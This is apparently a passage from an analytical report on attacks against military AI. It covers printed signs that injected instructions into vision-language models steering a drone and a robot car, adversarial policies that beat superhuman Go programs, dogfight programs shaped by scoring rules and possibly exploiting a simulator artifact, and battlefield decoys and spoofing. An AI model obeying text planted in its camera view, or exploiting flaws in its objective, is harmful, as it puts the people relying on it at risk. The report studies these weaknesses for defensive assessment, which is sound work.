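The drone results come from simulation, and only the robot-car tests used printed signs. In simulated runs with a choice of two roofs, the drone always picked the clear one when there was no sign. With a sign marking the cluttered roof as safe, it landed there in 92% of runs.

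Even without an attack, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer a third of the time, so the sign accounted for only 18 percentage points of the 51.3%. In the robot-car tests, the researchers compared the attack sign with no sign at all. A sign with harmless words would have shown more clearly how much of the effect came from the message.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the sign's message affected its decisions. In one robot-car trial, it identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but still instructed the car to proceed because the sign implied that this was safe. Better perception would therefore not have helped.

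Ordinary adversarial patterns did poorly against such systems. On a third model, a pattern covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time in the landing task, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. Signs are also easier to transfer between models, because any model that can read may understand the same words. The researchers found signs that worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, but other signs failed, including some obvious commands.

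Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The weakness may also be easier to remove from a weapon than from a robot car. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car on a public road has to respond to strangers, such as construction workers directing traffic. A weapon has no comparable need to follow instructions on signs. Its software may still need to read them, because software that ignored all writing would also ignore the word "ambulance".

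### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes the best-known field test of a military detector. A group of US Marines got past a system built to spot approaching people, and they did it without any specially designed pattern. The system was part of Squad X, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to give infantry squads AI and autonomous machines as partners. Scharre's source for the story was Phil Root, whom DARPA (2019) names as the programme's manager.

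According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the engineers spent six days training the system on Marines walking in front of it. On the seventh day, Root challenged eight Marines to touch the sensor undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (300 yards in WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023)). Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a small fir tree and walked up to the sensor behind it.

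The system had learned to recognise people walking, and a somersaulting person was unlike its training data. The Marines did not need a copy of the model or a computer to find this weakness, because they had watched the system being trained for six days and knew roughly what it could recognise.

This is an anecdote about one system on one day. Neither account gives a detection rate for Marines walking normally that afternoon, so the detector may have missed some people who weren't trying to hide. Six days of the same few people walking is also very little training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023. The test is still a good example of what testers can learn by letting ordinary soldiers try to beat a system.

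### RAND's case for simpler methods

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic papers imply. An attacker must know a lot about the model and have a practical way to put an adversarial pattern in front of the sensor, but cannot choose the camera's distance or angle. Cheaper methods without these difficulties often work as well. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that attackers who already have access to a system's software or data will often find it more practical to interfere with those than to calculate an adversarial input.

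RAND's direct evidence that simpler methods can work better comes from an audio experiment, which tried to stop a program from identifying speakers in recordings of Mandarin Chinese. The program identified speakers correctly 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, but adding static cut it to 56% and lowering the recording quality to 32%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, because other researchers had designed it for a different task, disrupting transcription. RAND also noted a newer method that succeeded in 70–100% of over-the-air laboratory tests. The finding is therefore good evidence that crude methods can work, but weaker evidence that they beat the best specialised ones.

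RAND also argues that software may be able to follow a vehicle on video even if a pattern hides it in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the software would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. But this calculation assumes, as RAND acknowledges, that errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle might then stay hidden for a long stretch and reappear when the angle changes.

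The report also recommends combining sensors, provided that the software handles conflicting readings well, because a printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar.

### What the newer results change

The 2026 studies mostly support RAND on hiding vehicles from the air. Neither Woo and Lee nor Shrestha and colleagues showed that an opponent without inside knowledge could reliably hide a moving vehicle from an unfamiliar drone across a wide range of heights and angles.

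*FlyTrap* is a stronger challenge because it reports attacks that affected three commercial drones without access to their software. The effect lasted through enough consecutive frames to change the drones' flight, which a model that treats errors in each frame as independent would not predict. The attacks took place at short distances, but those drones normally operate at such distances, so RAND's conclusion about distant surveillance should not be extended to every small drone.

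*CHAI* weakens the argument about knowledge, because an attacker who writes a sign needs far less technical information than one who designs a pattern for a particular model. Burbano and colleagues still assumed, however, that the attacker knew the system's instructions. The result applies only where a language model helps to make decisions. It also fits RAND's broader point, because a sign is simple and cheap.

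As with decoys, retraining helps only once the weapon's owner has noticed the attack. RAND estimated that a software update could take hours, whereas training people and changing tactics would take weeks. Humphreys similarly said that any one paint scheme on the striped trucks seen in Ukraine would have "a brief shelf life", according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). An attack that hides something is harder to notice, because the owner sees an empty field and has no reason to investigate.

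RAND left decoys for later work, so its reassuring findings do not apply to them. A pattern that hides a vehicle has to keep working as the camera moves, because a single clear detection can reveal the vehicle, whereas a decoy has to be classified as a target only once, by a weapon that is ready to fire. A decoy also doesn't depend on fine detail, since a full-sized dummy tank is visible from as far away as a real one.

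## Experiments on systems that learn to compete

Printed patterns, umbrellas and written signs work by putting something unusual in front of a camera. An opponent may also be able to make a trained system fail by moving in an unusual way, even if the system beats every normal opponent. Researchers have tested this mostly in games, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes) by playing millions of rounds against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, should remove obvious weaknesses because each copy can exploit the other's mistakes.

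### Opponents that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat simulated two-legged robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. An opponent trained to make one particular system fail is called an adversarial policy. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

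The researchers then repeated the test with a runner that could not see where the blocker was.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

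Strange behaviour alone did not beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so a tester who tried only such behaviour would have judged the runner safe. The method also had limits in a sumo game, where falling over means losing. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one of its three opponents fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

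Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. But the new adversary had to trip the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking, so the retraining may have removed some of the original weakness.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

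The robots were clumsy by human standards, so perhaps they lost only because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, which at first played at random, against frozen copies of KataGo, and switched to stronger versions as the adversary improved. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

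The first adversary made KataGo end the game too early and lose on points, but only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

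The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single ranking of strength would have predicted this. Giving KataGo more search helped only partly. With ten million steps of search per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50.

People could learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other people have since used the same idea against four other Go programs. The adversary itself, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against one of these programs and 3.5% against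 another. Pelrine probably did better because a person can understand the general idea and adjust it. People may therefore need only some instruction to exploit a weakness that takes a laboratory to find.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

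KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired version at the same search setting as before.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this repair and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The researchers trained new adversaries against all three defences and gave the defending programs 65,536 steps of search per move.

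| Repair | Fresh adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. A person would find the new forms only slightly different from the old one and no harder to stop. An adversary trained against a slightly earlier version of KataGo found an unrelated weakness that led the program to give away two stones for nothing.

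Retraining still gave some protection. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of games when that version used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when that version used 4,096. A small computer on a drone may not have time for the extra search.

Because the new network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the Go research, plausibly suggests that the program sees too few ring-shaped groups in self-play to learn how they work. The commenter also thinks each adversary probably finds one or two of many flaws and then stops searching.

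In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them once they were known. Most of an owner's computing would therefore go to finding attacks before an enemy uses them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training a system against a varied group of opponents helps protect it from exploitation, but has not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several training methods in a fighting game and found that those that used a group of opponents generally produced policies that were harder to exploit. But a program trained to exploit the policies eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. People also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

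A buyer who compares programs only by playing them against each other can miss differences in how easily an adversary could exploit them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The study trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

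*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simple retraining did not protect well against its attack in games with several parties. A more elaborate defence worked, but only in a one-on-one contest where the defender already knew the attacker's program.

Finding weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations a fixed policy handles badly, without having to train an opponent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with games in which players can gain by cooperating. In these games, a simple adversary ruins the game for everyone, which reveals nothing about the policy under test. When the researchers required the adversary to play sensibly, they found more informative faults, such as one policy's reliance on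 other players always moving round it clockwise. Owners can use these methods too, and the same researchers used theirs to train policies that were harder to exploit.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between eight teams whose programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun battles. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Heron's program took 15 valid shots in the five fights and Banger took none, according to a US Navy squadron commander in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) mistakenly gives this shot count, 15–0, as the score.

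Heron's program had an obvious habit of turning straight towards its opponent, firing head-on and swerving away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision (Center for Public Integrity, *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*). Training rules forbid American pilots to practise this shot, and pilots normally keep at least 500 feet apart. A real pilot who destroyed an enemy at such close range might also fly into the debris.

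The contest's rules encouraged the habit. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the scoring from the point of view of the Lockheed Martin team, which came second. No simulated bullets flew. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

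(3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet, so programs scored more by getting close. The score did not depend on the direction of the attack or the risk of a collision. The programs also received the position, speed and health of both aircraft without sensor errors.

Lockheed's program also learned to shoot head-on. It switched between three policies. Its designers rewarded one for getting behind the enemy, as human pilots try to do, and the other two mainly for pointing at the enemy and scoring hits, from any direction. Those two learned to attack from the front. Two separate teams thus arrived at similar tactics, which suggests that the scoring strongly influenced what their programs learned. Heron's skill was still real within the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, credits Heron's accurate head-on shooting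 for its 16–4 win over Lockheed in the final.

Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew what to expect, but still lost all five fights against Heron's program. In the last one, the pilot survived the opening passes with hard turns before losing. Five losses are weak evidence that there is no good way to beat the program. Go players missed KataGo's flaw for years, and the organisers' account describes no test of Heron's program against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

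Pope and colleagues' results show why such a test matters. They chose the version with the best combined record against three test opponents, but a later version did better against one of the three. None of their basic policies was best against every opponent and from every starting position.

Col. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, suggested that the winning AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). If so, it was exploiting the simulator as well as its opponents. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reports that in 2023 an AI flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16, in a mock dogfight against a human pilot, with people aboard who could take over.

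### Steering a swarm

In many experimental drone swarms, each drone keeps its place by reacting to those around it. It may avoid anything too close, stay near its neighbours and match their direction. The drones also react to an opponent that gets close enough.

*Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment* (2019) models defenders that drive an attacking swarm as dogs drive sheep, relying on the attackers' tendency to keep away from them. The researchers wrote all the attackers' rules, including the one that makes them avoid defenders. Designers would have less reason to include that rule in a drone built to crash into its target. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020), a hostile swarm instead corrals drones that are surrounding a target and opens a gap between them.

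An opponent may also need to mislead only one drone in a swarm. In simulations, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) found cases in which giving one drone a false position caused others to crash. A neighbour hit an obstacle while trying to keep its place when the rules put formation first, and drones ran into each other even when the rules put avoiding collisions first.

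Evidence from real drones is more reassuring but more limited. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten drones outdoors and sent in an intruder. The flock turned sharply and spread out, then lined up again within seconds. The researchers had tuned the flock to respond quickly to disturbances, which helps it escape a threat but might also make it easier for an opponent to steer. A single intruder is a much milder test than an opponent who keeps trying to drive the flock somewhere.

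### Practice against a copy

Simulation lets researchers repeat an encounter and change one thing, as Gleave and colleagues did when they hid the blocker. It also makes large samples easy to collect. A thousand games measure a win rate to within about three percentage points. Five fights are much less informative, since a pilot with an even chance in each would lose all five about once in 32 tries. Most usefully, researchers can train an adversary to find out how badly a system does against an opponent trying to beat it.

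An enemy rarely gets as much practice as the adversaries in these experiments. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries trained for 20 million time steps against a policy that never changed, and the main Go adversary used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one powerful graphics processor. In combat, people may die in each trial, and the weapon's owner may change its software between trials. Go games also last long enough for an adversary to build up a strange position, while a drone's final approach may last seconds. But Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the rules are fixed, the choice of moves is small and the programs are far better than people. The programs' failure even under these conditions is a reason to doubt that strong average performance will protect a weapon.

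An enemy could get some of the missing practice from captured weapons. Wang and colleagues only needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, without reading its internal numbers. If an enemy can run the network on a captured weapon's computer in the same way, encrypting the model may not be enough to prevent an attack. The enemy would also need a realistic simulation of the weapon's sensors and flight, or many real flights.

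A copy can also behave differently from the original. Lockheed's team ran identical software on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss, until the team rounded the numbers. An attack that depends on precise timing might fail for the same reason, though a broad weakness like KataGo's would probably still be exploitable.

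An enemy without a copy of the system could practise on a similar one. The Go adversary won only 3.5% and 6.1% of its games against two unfamiliar programs, so an attack transferred this way would probably usually fail at first. But Pelrine also beat one of those programs, Leela Zero, by hand, so people who understood the weakness might make the attack succeed much more often.

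## What has been seen in current wars

Researchers cannot rerun an attack in Ukraine with one detail changed, as they can with a game. Public knowledge of countermeasures there comes from photographs, from experts who infer a purpose from them, and from statements by two armies with reasons to mislead each other. A photograph can show that soldiers painted a truck, but not whether the paint protected it. Measuring a countermeasure's effect would require comparing how often weapons hit with and without it, and neither army has published such a comparison for any of the countermeasures below.

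| Countermeasure | Best evidence that an army used it | Best evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Satellite photographs | Official statement about computer vision in general |
| Striped trucks | Photographs | Expert inference, and a Ukrainian officer's denial |
| Mannequins | Photographs and video | Expert inference about their purpose |
| Dummy launchers | Video | Official statement about human operators |
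| Decoy drones | Wreckage and official counts | Official counts of launches and hits |
| Navigation spoofing | Official reports of drones that strayed | Official counts that mix it with other causes |

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, old tyres began to appear on the wings of Russian bombers. A satellite photograph taken on 28 August shows a Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. The War Zone, a military news site, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored image of the target.

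Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed this, according to *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026). In September 2024, Moore called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane from above.

Moore probably had better information than most commentators, but was talking about AI models and data in general. The remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse a trained model, but doesn't show that they caused any Ukrainian missile to miss a bomber. The War Zone's theory was also about seekers that match images, which may react to tyres differently from a model that sorts objects into classes.

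Russia's use of old tyres to protect its bombers is weak evidence that the tyres work. They cost almost nothing, so an air force would have good reason to try them without knowing whether they help.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian military trucks with bold stripes started to circulate at the end of May 2026. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported one on 30 May, and trucks with a second, swirling design soon followed. The designs resemble the dazzle paint of the First World War, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

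The timing fits the usual explanation that the paint is meant to defeat software. Ukraine had recently stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made drone with a reported price of $6,000. RFE/RL describes how the Hornet reportedly works: software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then dives on it without further help. Paint that stopped the software from flagging a truck could save it, even though a person looking at the same picture would recognise the truck at once.

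Humphreys, whose team spoofed the drone at White Sands, thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realise because it makes a truck look unlike the images the model was trained on. He expects each pattern to work until the drone's owner retrains the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, also told RFE/RL that unfamiliar patterns would affect a detector. Both reasoned from how classifiers generally behave, and neither described a test of this paint against a Ukrainian drone.

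Branka Marijan, who studies military technology at the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, told France 24 in June 2026 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat. The France 24 article, available on Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, also quotes a Russian military blogger who doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms but said that only combat would show whether they did.

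Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian commander whose regiment flies attack drones, was much more certain. He said on 3 June that the stripes would not hinder strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He gave no figures, and would be unlikely to tell the Russians if the paint were working. But his claim could easily be true of drones that a person steers all the way to the target.

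It is unclear how many Ukrainian drones fit that description. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's own group, says that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes, but Toggweiler's report of an earlier test with autonomous drones suggests there have been exceptions. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade has described using a drone called Bumblebee, which can pick out a target and steer itself to it with or without a pilot. The paint could therefore have a large effect on some drones flying over a road and none on others flying over the same road.

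### The risk in retraining

Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to people, so they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, either directly or through a drone's camera. Developers could also train drones to recognise the stripes and treat any vehicle that has them as hostile, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck.

Marijan warned that this could endanger civilians. A model trained too aggressively on one pattern might also pick out harmless lookalikes, including company logos on civilian vehicles and printing on buildings. Ukraine's drones search for targets on roads that civilians share with the army, so even a low error rate could matter. Suppose 20 striped military trucks and 980 civilian vehicles use a road. A retrained model that flags 90% of the trucks and 1% of the civilian vehicles would flag 18 trucks and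 about 10 civilian vehicles, so more than a third of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

Developers can reduce this risk by training the model on the exact patterns seen so far, but a new paint pattern may then defeat it. Newdick cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend too much time on such problems and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. Training the model to recognise any boldly patterned vehicle would work for longer, but the model would probably mistake more delivery vans for military vehicles. De Cubber would accept the shorter-lived solution, because he said a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

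A person who checks each target can catch many of these errors. A weapon without that check would act on them, and an opponent could cause them just by repainting a truck. No published case shows that this has happened in Ukraine.

### Mannequins and dummy launchers

In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of dummy Russian air-defence positions beside roads in occupied territory, with mannequins in military clothing. Ukrainian drones have been attacking the small mobile teams that shoot at drones from the real positions since at least May. The channel's analysts said the dummies were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026).

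A day or so later, UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* dropped the word "likely" and stated as fact that the Russians wanted to distract drones with machine vision. The summary of Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, even names Russian AI systems as the ones that might mistake a mannequin for a soldier. All three reports use the same channel's pictures, so they amount to one observation and one guess about the mannequins' purpose.

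Mannequins can fool people too. *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (Rivero, 2024) describes mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv in the first weeks of the invasion, when drones that chose their own targets were not the concern. A dummy position may also work without drawing a strike, if it leads Ukrainian planners to route their drones around it.

The evidence about who is meant to be fooled is better for dummy launchers. In early December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade released video of a fake Kozerog launcher that its drone operators had found. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, said that after Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian operators search the area for the weapon. The Russians leave the dummy in view near the real weapon, which they hide much more carefully, so the operators may find the dummy first and stop looking. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy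 Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* also reports Falin's account of a wrecked tank that the Russians had disguised as the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby.

This trick exploits the searchers' habit of accepting the first plausible answer. An autonomous weapon that attacked the first object to pass its confidence threshold would have the same weakness in a more rigid form, since it would not check whether the launcher was suspiciously easy to see. Falin was describing people, so extending the point to autonomous weapons is an inference. The dummy in the video failed, because the brigade recognised it. Ukrainian records would list a successful dummy as a destroyed launcher.

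Russia is also spending heavily on decoys. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that it has imported about €110 million worth of aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other weapons, mostly from China, under a customs code for plastic sheeting. The trade-data firm Import Genius concluded that these were inflatable dummies. According to Brüggmann, some dummies now imitate a vehicle's heat and radio emissions and can deceive radar. If so, adding a second sensor would do little to help a weapon distinguish them from real vehicles.

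The €110 million shows that Russian buyers expect the dummies to be useful, but not how many Ukrainian drones have hit one. RFE/RL reports that Russia has also tried a cheaper method, painting the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto bare concrete.

### Decoy drones

Much better figures exist for the cheap decoys that Russia launches alongside its Shahed attack drones. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya return a radar echo similar to a Shahed's. They are meant to deceive Ukraine's air defences, which combine radar, software and human crews, so they test a whole defence system rather than one autonomous weapon.

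In early 2025, decoys made up about half of the drones in most Russian attacks on Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025). Anokhin (2026) calculated from official counts, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, that their share fell to about 40% in the last quarter of the year. In April 2026, Russia launched 6,583 drones, of which 4,335 were armed types, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. That left 2,248 decoys, or 34%.

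More recent figures do not count decoys separately. In the week of 22–28 November 2026, Ukraine counted more than 1,960 drones, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The rest, about 43%, were ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas. Decoys must therefore have made up less than 43% of the launches, but their exact share cannot be calculated from the published figures.

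### What the decoys cost each side

A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. The Gerbera's price is well below the $10,000 ceiling that Maurin gives for decoys. If one of Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drones reliably destroys one Gerbera, the two sides spend about the same. If it takes two, Ukraine spends up to two and a half times as much as Russia. Russia can launch 20 to 30 decoys for the price of a single $60,000 Shahed.

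Defenders can't safely ignore a Gerbera even when they recognise it. Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, warned in October 2025 that Gerberas can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Others carry reconnaissance equipment that helps locate Ukrainian radars, as Militarnyi's *OSINT* reports. Russia has since built a larger version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to Ukrainian military intelligence's analysis of wreckage (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). One with a warhead turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September.

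Arming a few decoys makes the harmless ones more useful, because the defender can't safely ignore any of them. Suppose one Gerbera in twenty carries explosives that would do $100,000 of damage. A defender who can't tell which ones are armed should expect an average of $5,000 of damage from each Gerbera, so it is worth firing a $2,500 interceptor at every one. This is true even if the software recognises every Gerbera, so retraining a classifier to recognise them solves the problem only when they are all harmless.

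### Do they draw fire?

Figures for April 2026 suggest that Ukraine counted more than nine in ten Russian decoys as stopped. Russia launched 2,248 decoys that month. Ukraine failed to stop 722 drones and Russian drones hit 595 targets, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. If each hit took one drone, only 127 drones got through and hit nothing, and these would include any decoys that got through, unless many decoys hit targets themselves.

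Ukraine clearly did not count most decoys as having got through. But the figures don't show how many interceptors the decoys used up, because Ukraine's count of stopped drones includes those it jammed as well as those it shot down, and can include drones that vanished. In July 2025 Ihnat said that the "lost" category included decoys, according to *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025). A Gerbera that flew into a field after a jammer disrupted its navigation may not have used up any interceptors.

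Researchers can also test whether armed drones hit their targets more often when more decoys fly with them. Anokhin lists the five nights in December 2025 when Russian drones did worst.

| Night | Drones launched | Share that were decoys | Hits per 100 armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 54% | 20 |
| 12–13 December | 460 | 41% | 18 |
| 13–14 December | 138 | 38% | 12 |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 37% | 10 |
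| 26–27 December | 519 | 42% | 8 |

The monthly average was 29 hits per 100 armed drones, so four of the year's bigger raids did much worse than usual. Anokhin notes that large raids generally contain a higher share of decoys. But large raids also often fly deep into Ukraine, while many of the successful small ones hit places near the front, so the lower hit rate may not mean that decoys don't help. Large raids usually include missiles too. Anokhin thinks their main purpose is to exhaust the defences so that the missiles get through, in which case the benefit would be in missile hits.

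Across the five nights, armed drones did best when decoys were most common. This is weak evidence that decoys help, since there are only five cases and Anokhin chose them for their poor results. Measuring the effect would require comparing raids of similar size on similar targets with different numbers of decoys.

Ukraine's main answer to the decoys was to shoot drones down more cheaply. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine greatly expanded its use of interceptor drones in the spring of 2026. Russian launches then declined for a while. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Rushton reports more than 4,000 in October. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the others. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds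 in a week*, calculates that 255 jet-powered drones got through, compared with only about 70 of the others.

The jets may make the existing decoys less useful. A foam drone with a propeller can imitate a slow Shahed's radar echo, but it can't keep up with a jet that flies at up to 600 kilometres an hour, so defenders may be able to tell the two apart by speed.

### False navigation signals

People choose the target coordinates for most Shahed drones before launch, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. But an autonomous weapon also has to navigate to the area it will search, and a false satellite signal can mislead both kinds of weapon in the same way.

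Published figures don't separate spoofing from other ways of stopping a drone. Ukrinform, for example, reports that Ukraine "shot down or jammed" 349 of 433 drones and missiles in an attack in October 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) is more detailed, with separate categories for drones reported as lost and those that flew back to Russia or Belarus. A false position could make a drone turn back, but so could a fault or plain jamming. The number of lost drones is therefore not a count of successful spoofing, and it is even less reliable because it includes decoys.

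Russia's improvements to its Shahed drones are indirect evidence that Ukraine's electronic warfare was hampering them. Anokhin reports that newer Shaheds carry antennas that better resist it. Such antennas can exploit the fact that false signals tend to come from a single direction. More of the drones also carry a video camera and a modem, which let an operator correct the course in flight.

The share of launched Russian drones that hit something rose in the same period, from 2.6% in February 2025 to 15.7% in April and 17.3% in December. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* similarly puts the rate at 15 to 20% and describes an "adaptation race". Anokhin attributes the rise partly to the antennas, and also to the cameras and the choice of targets closer to the front. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes, and a drone with a better antenna may have hit its target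 only because it had a shorter distance to fly.

With the camera and modem, an operator can see the ground and may notice that the drone is in the wrong place, which makes spoofing less effective. But defenders can detect or jam the video signal.

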